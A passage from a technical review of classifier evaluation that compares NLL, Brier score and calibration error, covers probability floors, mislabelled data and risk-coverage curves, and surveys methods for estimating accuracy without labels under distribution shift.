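A single prediction can change average NLL substantially. A model that gives 0.99 confidence to every answer and is right 99% of the time has an average NLL of 0.056. If it instead gave the correct label a probability of 10⁻¹² in one of 1,000 cases, that case would have a loss of 27.6 and raise the average by 0.028, or about 50%. Accuracy would change by at most 0.1 percentage points.

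Such a case may be what a safety team wants to find. But it may also come from a rounding rule or a labelling mistake, and the average is the same either way.

### Probability floors

If a model assigns zero probability to the correct label, its NLL is infinite, so evaluation code usually replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum.

| Floor | Loss from one zero | Added to the average over 1,000 cases |
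|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 0.007 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.014 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 0.028 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | 0.035 |

The choice is arbitrary, and it can determine the result. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested models that return probabilities over a list of options supplied by the user. One commercial model, Jev, rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so small ones become zero. It gave the correct label a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the data set.

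The highest share of zeros, 7%, was on HateXplain, where models sort social media posts into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Jev's Brier score there was 0.704, almost the same as the 0.702 of the open model Tev1-4B. But with a floor of 10⁻¹², Jev's NLL was 2.992 and Tev1-4B's was 1.297. Each zero adds 27.6 to the total before averaging, so the zeros account for about 1.9 of Jev's NLL. A floor of 10⁻³ would have cut Jev's NLL to about 1.5, much closer to Tev1-4B's but still worse.

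On CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, the NLL ranking probably depended on the floor. Jev had a worse NLL than Tev1-4B (0.152 against 0.130) despite higher accuracy and a better Brier score. Even if Jev gave zero probability to only 0.4% of the correct labels, those cases added 0.11 to its NLL. With a floor of 10⁻³, Jev's NLL would be roughly 0.07. Tev1-4B's would fall too, but probably by less.

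Floors can also affect calibration results, because engineers fit the temperature by minimising NLL. When Iqbal and colleagues changed the floor they used for fitting, Jev's ECE after temperature scaling moved by up to 3.1 percentage points.

A high floor is only a partial solution because it breaks strict propriety. With a floor of 0.01 and an event whose true probability is 0.015, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.078, while a forecast of zero has an expected loss of 0.069. In general, a forecast of zero has a lower expected loss than an honest one for any event less likely than about 2.7 times the floor. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, capped the log score in a training reward at the equivalent of a 0.0001 floor, so they do not claim that the reward is strictly proper everywhere.

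### Mislabelled data

Mislabeled test examples make the problem worse, because the best models are often the most confident on them. In a hypothetical two-class task, model D always identifies the true class and gives it a probability of 0.999999. Model E is right 97% of the time, with a confidence of 0.97. A random 2% of the test labels are wrong.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| NLL, correct labels | 0.000001 | 0.135 |
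| NLL, 2% of labels wrong | 0.276 | 0.200 |
| Brier score, 2% of labels wrong | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| Accuracy, 2% of labels wrong | 98.0% | 95.1% |

NLL now ranks model D, the perfect classifier, second. Model D is overconfident about the labels recorded in the file, so the score is correct as a measure of how well it predicts those labels, but users care about the true class. With a probability floor of 10⁻³, model D's NLL would be 0.138 and it would rank first again.

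It therefore helps to look at the cases with the highest losses before drawing conclusions from an average. Those with correct labels are the model's most serious errors, and the rest are labeling errors in the test data.

### NLL can fall when calibration doesn't improve

Average NLL depends on the class balance, as in the harm-detector example, and Iqbal and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. They resampled their test sets to match randomly drawn class frequencies, leaving the examples within each class unchanged. On HWU64, a set of home-assistant requests in 64 categories, the strongest shift lowered Jev's NLL by 0.073 on average but raised its ECE by 1.5 points. NLL fell for six of the seven systems on this data set, and ECE rose for all seven.

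The new mixtures probably contained more of the categories on which the models had low losses. For Jev, the floor also makes the average unstable. Each zero adds 27.6 to the total loss, so drawing three fewer zeros among the 1,076 test cases would lower NLL by more than 0.07.

### What the Brier score gains and hides

The two-class Brier score is at most 1 for each case, so one very wrong prediction in 1,000 adds at most 0.001 to the average. The predicted probabilities don't need a floor, and a few wrong labels can't dominate the score.

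The Brier score barely improves when a model provides useful information about rare classes. Suppose 100 of a million messages are dangerous. One detector gives every message a 0.0001 probability of being dangerous. A second gives a probability of 0.05 to each of 1,000 suspicious messages, 50 of which are dangerous, and about 0.00005 to each of the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second is useful, because reviewers could find half the dangerous messages by reading 0.1% of the traffic. Its Brier score is only 2.5% lower than the first detector's, whereas its NLL is 27% lower.

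Sampling noise or a slight change in the scores of harmless messages could easily hide a difference of 2.5%. The Brier score is a reasonable choice when classes are fairly common and labels are unreliable. For rare harms, it needs at least a separate figure for the rare class.

Brier scores and NLL are hard to interpret without a baseline. On HateXplain, a forecast of one third for each class would get a Brier score of 0.667 and an NLL of 1.099. Jev and Tev1-4B did worse than this on both scores, although they chose the correct class more often than random guessing would.

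### What ECE leaves out

A forecast that always gives the base rate has an ECE of zero, even though it can't identify which messages are harmful. A program that gave every message in the harm detector's new traffic a 0.02 probability of harm would therefore have a lower ECE than the real detector, whose ECE is 0.053.

After recalibration, the detector would have the lower NLL, at 0.082 against 0.098, while ECE would be zero for both. So a low ECE is informative only alongside a measure of how well the forecasts separate the classes.

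ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.69 and are right 50% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.71 and are right 90% of the time. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.70 separates the two groups. Each group has a gap of 0.19 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.19. With 15 bins, both groups fall into the bin from 0.667 to 0.733. Mean confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 0.70, so ECE is zero.

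Small samples bias the estimate upwards. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, luck will make accuracy in each bin differ from confidence, and the absolute value turns every such difference into an error. In a bin with *n* answers and a true accuracy of *a*, the expected gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{\pi n}}.$$

A calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers, with confidences spread evenly from 0.70 to 0.90, would have an expected ECE of about 0.031 when the answers are split into ten bins of 100. With 10,000 answers in ten bins, the expected ECE would be about 0.010. Using more bins would increase this upward bias because each bin would hold fewer answers.

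An increase in ECE caused by resampling can look like an effect of shift. Iqbal and colleagues found that resampling their test sets with the original class frequencies raised ECE by 0.05 to 1.4 points, because some examples appeared several times and others not at all. On a set of financial news sentences, resampling alone raised Jev's ECE by 1.1 points, and moderate shift added only 0.2. They therefore measured shift effects against a resampled control. This control may not remove all the bias, since resampling to simulate a strong shift can draw the same few examples many times.

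### Errors that cancel

Pooling can hide miscalibration even in a very large test set. Yan and Guo trained language models of three sizes to choose among listed options in Chinese, then tested them on 307,900 decisions in four domains. They fitted one temperature for each model. For the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, the results were:

| ECE | All domains pooled | General | Medical | Legal | Finance |
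|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before temperature scaling | 1.07% | 3.03% | 0.17% | 5.70% | 1.50% |
| After temperature scaling | 0.28% | 1.69% | 1.13% | 4.03% | 3.06% |

Temperature scaling cut the pooled ECE by three quarters, leaving it lower than the ECE for any single domain, because errors in opposite directions cancelled inside the shared bins. The model was still overconfident by 1.4 points on general decisions, but it was now underconfident by 1.1 points on medical decisions and 2.0 points on financial ones. Someone using the model only for finance would have been better off without temperature scaling.

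Reporting ECE by domain fixes this only if the domains are known and large enough. For the largest model, the 4,300 legal decisions gave an interval of roughly 1.7% to 3.5%. A team with a few hundred examples from a new hospital would get a much wider interval.

### Alternatives to ordinary ECE

Several researchers have tried to reduce these problems. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues describe debiased calibration error and mean-sweep calibration error as less biased and less sensitive to the number of bins (*Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*). A third estimator, the KS-error, uses no bins.

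Soft-binned ECE lets each answer belong partly to several bins, with more weight on the nearest ones. Small changes in confidence then cause small changes in the score, so engineers can train a network on it directly. On CIFAR-100, adding a calibration term to the training loss cut ECE by 82% and accuracy by a relative 0.7%.

Published calibration scores may use different formulas. Karandikar and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root. Iqbal and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width and averaged the absolute gaps. Squaring gives more weight to the bins with the largest gaps, so for the same bins the squared version can't give a lower score than the absolute version.

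Smooth calibration error removes the bins altogether. If $p_i$ is the confidence of answer *i* and $y_i$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\text{smCE} = \max_{w}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\right|,$$

where *w* can be any function with values between −1 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1 in either direction. The function looks for a range of confidence where errors mostly go one way, and the limit on its slope stops it from treating nearly identical confidences very differently.

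In the example with confidences of 0.69 and 0.71, *w* can differ by at most 0.02 between the groups, so the smooth error is 0.5 × 0.19 × 0.02, or 0.0019. A low value is appropriate because moving every confidence to 0.70 would calibrate the model perfectly. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) showed that smooth calibration error is closely tied to how far forecasts would have to move to become calibrated.

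But the low figure does not show that half the answers in the first group are wrong, which might matter to a user who accepts answers above 0.60 and so accepts both groups. A smooth measure counts this as information the model failed to use, much like grouping loss, and detecting it requires a different metric.

### Can a forecaster improve its score by misreporting?

On a finite sample, a forecaster can sometimes get a lower measured calibration error by misreporting its probabilities, even though stating the true ones would make it perfectly calibrated in the long run. The calibrated model with 1,000 answers had an expected ECE of 0.031 with ten bins. If it instead gave every answer a confidence of 0.80, its average accuracy, all the answers would fall into one bin. The expected ECE would drop by two thirds, to about 0.010, but the confidences would no longer show which answers were safer.

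Forecasters who make predictions one after another can also improve their calibration by stating probabilities they don't believe. Suppose that events forecast at 0.5 have so far happened less than half the time. If the forecaster knows that the next event is certain, stating 0.5 instead of 1 moves the observed frequency for the 0.5 forecasts closer to 0.5.

In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a calibration measure truthful if stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty, at least approximately. All the existing measures they examined, including smooth calibration error, were far from truthful. For some simple sequences, a dishonest forecaster's total penalty could stay at zero or grow extremely slowly, while an honest forecaster's grew much faster. They proposed computing smooth calibration error on random subsets of the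 predictions, which makes honesty optimal up to a constant factor.

In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), Hartline, Hu and Wu removed the constant factor for forecasts scored as one batch. Their measure splits the forecasts into two bins at a threshold and averages the error over all thresholds.

Developers who try 20 recalibration methods and keep the one with the lowest ECE on a small test set will tend to favour methods that flatten differences in confidence. This selection can produce the same result as deliberate misreporting. A truthful calibration measure removes the incentive, but calibration is still not sufficient on its own, because a forecast that always gives the base rate has a measured error close to zero with enough data. NLL and the Brier score are strictly proper, so they already reward honest probabilities in expectation, but they combine calibration with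 other aspects of prediction quality.

### Calibration is not failure detection

Selective prediction requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee that. Model A is perfectly calibrated on shifted inputs, but its confidence is always 0.80, so it can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Model F is also right 80% of the time, but it gives 0.999 to its right answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.19, but checking the least confident fifth of its answers would catch every mistake.

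A risk–coverage curve shows the difference. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, accepts a growing share of them (the coverage) and records the error rate among those accepted (the risk).

| | Model A | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 20% | 0% |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 20% | 0% |
| Risk at 100% coverage | 20% | 20% |
| Area under the curve | 0.200 | 0.021 |

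Better models have a lower area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). For the satellite classifiers, Lehmann and colleagues subtracted the area for a perfect ordering from each model's AURC. This removes the effect of accuracy and leaves 0.179 for model A and 0 for model F.

Any recalibration that preserves the order of the answers leaves the curve unchanged. Model F therefore needs only a new confidence scale, which a small labelled sample could provide, while Model A needs new information about its inputs.

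Yan and Guo's models show that this happens in practice. Each row below comes from a single training run.

| Parameters | Pooled ECE | NLL | AURC | AURC above a perfect ordering | Accuracy on the most confident 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.3% | 0.431 | 3.40% | 1.89% | 92.5% |
| 2 billion | 0.6% | 0.417 | 3.08% | 1.75% | 93.2% |
| 4 billion | 1.0% | 0.371 | 2.52% | 1.48% | 94.7% |

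The largest model had the worst ECE but was the best at ranking its errors, even after adjusting for its higher accuracy. A team that chose by ECE would have picked the least useful model for passing difficult cases to a person. NLL and the Brier score ranked the three models correctly for this purpose.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023) argued in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* that researchers had split one practical problem into separate fields, each with its own tests. These fields worked on detecting misclassified images, detecting images from unknown sources, and improving uncertainty estimates. The paper compared their methods by AURC on a common benchmark that included several kinds of shift. A simple baseline, the highest softmax probability, performed best overall, and much of the apparent progress had come from narrow evaluations.

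AURC is also sensitive to single high-confidence errors. If a model makes one error in 1,000 answers and that error has the highest confidence, it raises the risk at every coverage level and adds about 0.0075 to the area. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking adds 0.0007, about one-eleventh as much. A single wrong label can cause the larger increase.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes counting accepted errors as a share of all cases, including the refused ones. An error at the top of the confidence ranking then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. This change substantially altered how 13 confidence-scoring methods ranked on five of six data sets. Some conclusions from earlier benchmarks may therefore depend on how AURC weights errors.

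Both areas average over all coverage levels, but a deployed system normally has one fixed threshold. Iqbal and colleagues set thresholds so that each model would answer 80% of the development examples, then changed the class frequencies. Averaged over 200 moderate shifts, the error rate among accepted answers rose by no more than 2.3 points for any model, but in the worst single case it rose by 35 points. A good curve on old data gives little protection against such a shift.

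### Which score better predicts practical benefit?

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) give the most direct comparison of NLL and ECE in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. They studied a method that estimates new class frequencies from unlabelled inputs and adjusts each forecast to match. The method works best with well-calibrated probabilities, so they first calibrated each classifier in several ways.

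In each run, they picked the calibration method with the best NLL on unshifted test data, and separately the one with the best ECE. They then compared how many points of accuracy the correction gained on shifted data. These are median gains at the largest sample size they tried:

| Shift | Chosen by NLL | Chosen by ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mild random shift | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, severe random shift | 5.75 | 5.74 |
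| CIFAR-10, one class rises to 90% | 17.36 | 16.45 |
| Retinal images, healthy share rises from 73% to 90% | 3.73 | 2.47 |

NLL was usually the better guide, with a few exceptions at smaller sample sizes. On CIFAR-10, the median ECEs of the calibration methods lay between 0.92% and 1.00%, so any one of them could easily have looked best by chance. NLL separated the methods more clearly, at 0.292 for temperature scaling and 0.272 for a version with an extra adjustment for each class.

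That adjustment matters because the correction requires the right average probability for every class, whereas ordinary ECE measures only the calibration of confidence in the predicted class. Iqbal and colleagues found a similar limitation in a simulation where they multiplied each class's probability by a random factor. This made the estimates of new class frequencies worse but raised ECE only from 0.010 to 0.012.

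However, better NLL and ECE don't guarantee that correcting for a shift in class frequencies will raise accuracy. On the retinal images, temperature scaling improved NLL from 0.64 to 0.57 and ECE from 8.7% to 3.7%. Alexandari and colleagues then lowered the share of healthy images to 50% and ran the correction with the old class frequencies taken from the labels. The correction reduced accuracy by 3.6 points without temperature scaling and by 65 points with it, because it treated the model's remaining class bias as a shift. When they took the old frequencies from the model's average predictions instead, accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

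NLL can also mislead when floors dominate it. On HateXplain, Jev had the worst NLL of the seven systems but the best AURC of the five not trained on the task. An operator choosing among those five by NLL would have rejected the system whose confidence worked best for selecting which answers to accept.

Karandikar and colleagues provide some evidence in favour of ECE. They chose temperatures by minimising soft-binned ECE instead of NLL, which gave lower ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, especially when the corruption was severe. But ECE is closely related to the score they had optimised. Alexandari and colleagues measured accuracy after adaptation, which neither ECE nor NLL measures directly, so their comparison is stronger evidence of practical benefit, though only for label shift.

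## What can be measured when correct answers are missing?

Accuracy, NLL and ECE compare predictions with correct labels, which are often missing after deployment. Some labels arrive late. A bank, for instance, has to wait until a loan ends to learn that the borrower has repaid it. Others exist for only part of the traffic, such as the messages that a harm detector flagged and a reviewer then read. Many never arrive. The operator still has every input and output, and researchers have proposed many ways to estimate accuracy from these.

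### Mean confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is mean confidence, which is off by exactly the signed calibration gap:

$$\text{mean confidence} = \text{accuracy} + \text{signed calibration gap}$$

On shifted inputs, model A's mean confidence is 0.80, which matches its accuracy. Model B's mean confidence is 0.99, but its accuracy is also 80%. A dashboard that estimates accuracy from mean confidence would show 99% for model B, the same figure as at deployment.

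NLL can be estimated similarly, by the average entropy of the forecasts, which equals the expected loss if the model's probabilities are right. This estimate is 0.500 for model A, which is correct, and 0.056 for model B, whose true NLL is 0.929. ECE cannot be estimated this way because these methods assume that the model is calibrated.

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a calibrated model's mean confidence is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. The paper also derives confidence intervals by treating each answer as a coin toss that comes up "correct" with a probability equal to its confidence. In simulations with calibrated confidences, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. But the intervals account only for chance variation in the sample, not for miscalibration.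 For 500 answers from model B, the interval would run from 98.0% to 99.8%.

Good calibration on old data does little to ensure that a classifier's mean confidence will be a good estimate of its accuracy after a shift. In one experiment, a logistic regression had a calibration error of only 0.1% before the shift. Under the strongest shift, its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, and its mean confidence, after recalibration on the old data, differed from its accuracy by 27 percentage points. Across seven kinds of classifier, the error of this estimate had a correlation of at least 0.98 with calibration error.

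Estimating accuracy this way is therefore as hard as keeping a model calibrated, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often comes with worse calibration on familiar data. In *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*, Mozafari, Siqueira Gomes and Gagné (2019) fit a temperature to unlabelled new inputs, using weights from the network's outputs in place of labels. Their method assumes covariate shift and requires known, unchanged class proportions.

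### Difference of confidences

The difference of confidences (DoC) method estimates accuracy after a shift by subtracting the fall in mean confidence from the old accuracy. It assumes that a model that was overconfident by five points before the shift is still overconfident by about five points afterwards. Its error is the change in the calibration gap (mean confidence minus accuracy), so it works well when the gap is stable. Kivimäki and colleagues write that DoC can beat mean confidence as an estimate of accuracy only if the gap grows, but it does so whenever the new gap has the same sign as the old one and is more than half as large.

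*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on 12 ImageNet networks and several natural shifts. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using mean confidence as the accuracy estimate reduced the error to 9.2 points, and subtracting the fall in confidence from the original accuracy reduced it to 7.2. A regression fitted on artificial corruptions, which predicted the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence, reduced it to 5.0.

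The method failed on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected to fool an ImageNet classifier, where its average error was 38.9 points even with the regression. Subtraction can also make the estimate worse when a network starts out underconfident, as several recent designs do. The underconfident two-class network described earlier has mean confidence and accuracy of 70% after the shift, so mean confidence is a correct estimate, but DoC predicts 80%.

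Guillory and colleagues also tried statistical distances, which measure how far the network's internal representations of the inputs have moved. One of these predicted accuracy as well as DoC did on new kinds of artificial corruption, but all of them did worse than mean confidence on natural shifts. A method that detects changes in the data may therefore be of little use for estimating how much accuracy has fallen.

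### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy on unlabelled inputs by counting low scores instead of averaging all scores. The score can be the network's confidence or the negative of its forecast's entropy. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses old labelled data to set a threshold so that the share of inputs scoring below it equals the network's error rate. If the network is wrong on 10% of those inputs, 10% of them score below the threshold. If 25% of new inputs score below it, ATC estimates an accuracy of 75%.

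ATC estimates accuracy correctly when the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it, because the two cancel. ATC sets the threshold so that this holds on old data, and assumes that it still holds on new data.

The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the shifts that Garg and colleagues tested. All methods used networks with temperature scaling fitted to the old data, and ATC used entropy. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks give different answers.

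| Shift | Mean confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes are the same but the test examples come from new subgroups, as when a network learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. ATC was still the best method there, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most uses.

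ATC can also fail when mean confidence is exactly right. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of about 0.98 on 80% of its inputs and about 0.70 on the harder 20%. Its accuracy is 92.4%, so ATC sets its threshold just above the lowest-scoring 7.6% of inputs, which make up 38% of the harder group. If that group grows to half of all inputs, 19% of inputs fall below the threshold and ATC estimates an accuracy of 81%. The true accuracy is 84%, which equals the mean confidence. In simulations with calibrated confidences, Kivimäki and colleagues also found that ATC underestimated accuracy, and that the error increased as the shift grew.

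None of these methods can detect model B's failure. Its outputs look the same before and after the shift, so any estimate computed from them alone must also stay the same.

### Agreement between networks

Comparing two networks' answers can provide information that one network's outputs lack. If the networks give different answers to the same input, at least one is wrong. But they can also make the same mistake, which probably explains the error of 17.9 points on Amazon reviews, where both networks started from the same pretrained language model.

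In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) took many networks trained for the same task and measured how often each pair agreed on old inputs and on new ones. When they plotted the two rates against each other after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into the matching position on a bell curve, the points often fell close to a straight line. On the data sets where this happened, old and new accuracy followed almost the same line. An operator can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on new inputs from its accuracy on old ones.

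For example, on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the line for agreement has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. A network with 95% accuracy on the old images has a probit value of 1.645. The line maps this to 1.154, which corresponds to 87.6% accuracy on the new images. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to true accuracies gives 83.6%. CIFAR-10.2 was the only one of six such data sets where the two slopes differed significantly, and it had the largest error.

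A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points where the linear pattern held. The errors were about 5 points where it did not hold, on tissue images from a new hospital and on images from wildlife cameras in new places. The operator can tell these cases apart without labels, because the agreement points scatter when the pattern fails. On the tissue images, the line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement, compared with over 97% on the datasets where the pattern held.

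The method needs at least three networks, but these can be snapshots from a single training run. With snapshots, the average error was 2.2 points on one new version of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The main danger is still that all the networks make the same mistakes. If spammers find a wording that every network misclassifies in the same way, the networks will keep agreeing.

### Reweighting the old labels

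Under covariate shift, old labels are still correct for their inputs, but some kinds of input have become more common. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, recalibrate the model with this in mind. Their method, PAPE, has four steps:

1. Train a separate classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Its odds, adjusted for the sizes of the two samples, estimate how much more common each kind of input has become.
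2. Use these ratios as weights while recalibrating the model's scores on the old labelled data.
3. Apply the recalibration to the scores of the new inputs.
4. Treat the results as true probabilities and compute the expected value of the metric.

Suppose that half of the earlier customers with a score of 0.70 were young, with a true probability of 0.90, and half were older, with a true probability of 0.50. If only a tenth of the new customers with that score are young, the weights lower the recalibrated value from 0.70 to 0.54.

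The last step works for any metric that averages over cases, so it could estimate NLL as well as accuracy. If step 3 correctly replaced model B's probability of 0.99 with 0.80, the estimate would be −0.8 ln 0.99 − 0.2 ln 0.01 = 0.929, which is the true NLL. Białek and colleagues tested only accuracy, AUC-ROC and the F score.

A test on US census data covered 959 combinations of model and data set and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people. It measured errors in standard errors, each about 0.9 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy. For accuracy, PAPE missed by 0.97 standard errors on average. Averaging the old results directly with the same weights missed by 1.04, ordinary recalibration by 1.08 and DoC by 1.13. ATC, which did best on images, missed by 1.58, hardly better than the 1.62 from assuming no change. Chance alone would give about 0.8 if performance were stable,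 so there was little room to improve on PAPE.

Like the weighted temperature scaling described earlier, PAPE requires that the relation between input and label stay the same and that the old data cover the new kinds of input. The published version, by Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), limits the method to binary classifiers on tabular data. Several of its authors work at NannyML, which makes monitoring software.

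### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier after a shift without assumptions that determine the new relation between inputs and labels. This holds even with unlimited labelled data from before the shift and unlimited unlabelled inputs from after it. Such assumptions would also be enough to determine the best possible classifier for the new data.

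The earlier flu example shows why. In October, when 10% of patients have flu, 26% of all patients have a fever with a cough. The probability of flu is about 0.31 with these symptoms and 0.03 without them. A classifier that uses these probabilities predicts "no flu" for everyone and is right 90% of the time.

In January, half of the patients have the symptoms. This could be label shift, with flu rising to 50% of patients and the classifier's accuracy falling to 50%. It could also be covariate shift, where another illness has made the symptoms more common but the probability of flu given the symptoms is still 0.31. Flu then affects about 17% of patients, and accuracy is 83%. The unlabelled records are identical in both cases, so mean confidence is 83% in both, which matches the accuracy under covariate shift but is 33 points too high under label shift.

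More unlabelled records would not help, but a few flu tests would. The theorem allows for methods that work on most shifts that occur in practice, and the results on ImageNet suggest that such methods exist, but a method that worked on past shifts may fail on the next one. Kivimäki and colleagues therefore advise using confidence-based estimates only where nobody expects the relation between input and label to change, and also monitoring the inputs for unfamiliar data.

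### Recent estimators

No estimator has since proved clearly best. When Kivimäki and colleagues compared three on synthetic data in batches of 500, the best one depended on the classifier. In their simpler task, the average error was 1.3 points for calibrated mean confidence, 1.6 for DoC and 4.9 for ATC, but ATC was best for random forests under the strongest shift. Batches of this size are closer to a monitor's daily volume than the thousands of images used in most earlier tests.

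Work from 2026 mostly adds outside information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing estimators rely on the outputs of the model under test and so inherit its biases, which is the problem model B illustrates. Its method combines the tested model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, then measures how well the tested model agrees with the combination. This could expose model B's mistakes if the outside model doesn't share them.

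*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on many models and data sets with known accuracy, then adapts it to a new model using a few reference results, if any are available. Its success presumably depends on how closely the new shift resembles past ones. Garg and colleagues found limits to such learning when they tested on new subpopulations of living things. A regression fitted to shifts in the old subpopulations reduced DoC's error from 24 points to 13, but ATC's error was 10 points without any regression.

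Choosing between models can be easier than estimating their accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for new hospitals without using labels from those hospitals. The best rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which for six models means the ranking swapped two adjacent models. According to the paper, estimating performance on unlabelled data is still an open problem.

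*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most of its estimator's errors stayed below 0.1 as the shift grew, though 0.1 is still ten percentage points. The method uses the class frequencies from training as its reference, so a real change in those frequencies might make its estimates wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about where the shift comes from. A deployed system can face a new population and faulty data at the same time.

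### The probability of the input

A generative model learns what the inputs look like, and the probability density $p(x)$ it can assign to each new input provides another signal. A low density might suggest that the input is unlike the training data.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN's photographs of house numbers. Glow assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. The average difference was about 1.1 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, or more than 3,000 bits per image. Models trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. The effect appeared in two other families of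 generative model as well. However, a model trained on house numbers assigned lower densities to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

Their explanation is that house-number images have similar average colours to CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie in the middle of the range the model has learned. Similarly, the density of a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away because small deviations in thousands of directions add up. Halving every coordinate of a typical sample raises its log-density by about 1,150, yet samples that close to the centre practically never occur.

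This suggests looking for densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed such a test for batches of inputs in 2019. Other researchers tried to remove the part of the density that has little to do with an image's content:

- Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blamed background pixels and divided the density by that of a second model, trained on noisy copies of the data. For clothing against digits, this raised the AUC-ROC from 0.089, far worse than guessing, to 0.994.
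- Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, noticed that simple images get high densities and corrected for how well each image compresses.
- Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models like Glow learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in most photographs, more than they learn what the photographs show.

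A better generative model would not fully solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh pointed out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020) that density depends on how the input is represented. A reversible change of coordinates loses no information but can change which inputs have the highest density. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues added in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood Out-of-Distribution Detection Paradox* (2024) that a region can have high density and still contain almost no probability if its volume is tiny. They combined the density with an estimate of the number of directions in which the data can vary near each input.

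Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not measure accuracy, since a classifier may classify an unusual photograph correctly, and the correct label for an ordinary input may have changed. But an unfamiliar batch is a good reason to collect labels.

### Small labelled audits

A random sample of current traffic with correct labels needs no assumption about the kind of shift, and it doesn't have to be large. These are the standard errors for the two models on shifted inputs:

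| Random labels | Accuracy, A or B | NLL, model A | NLL, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.260 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.130 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.058 |

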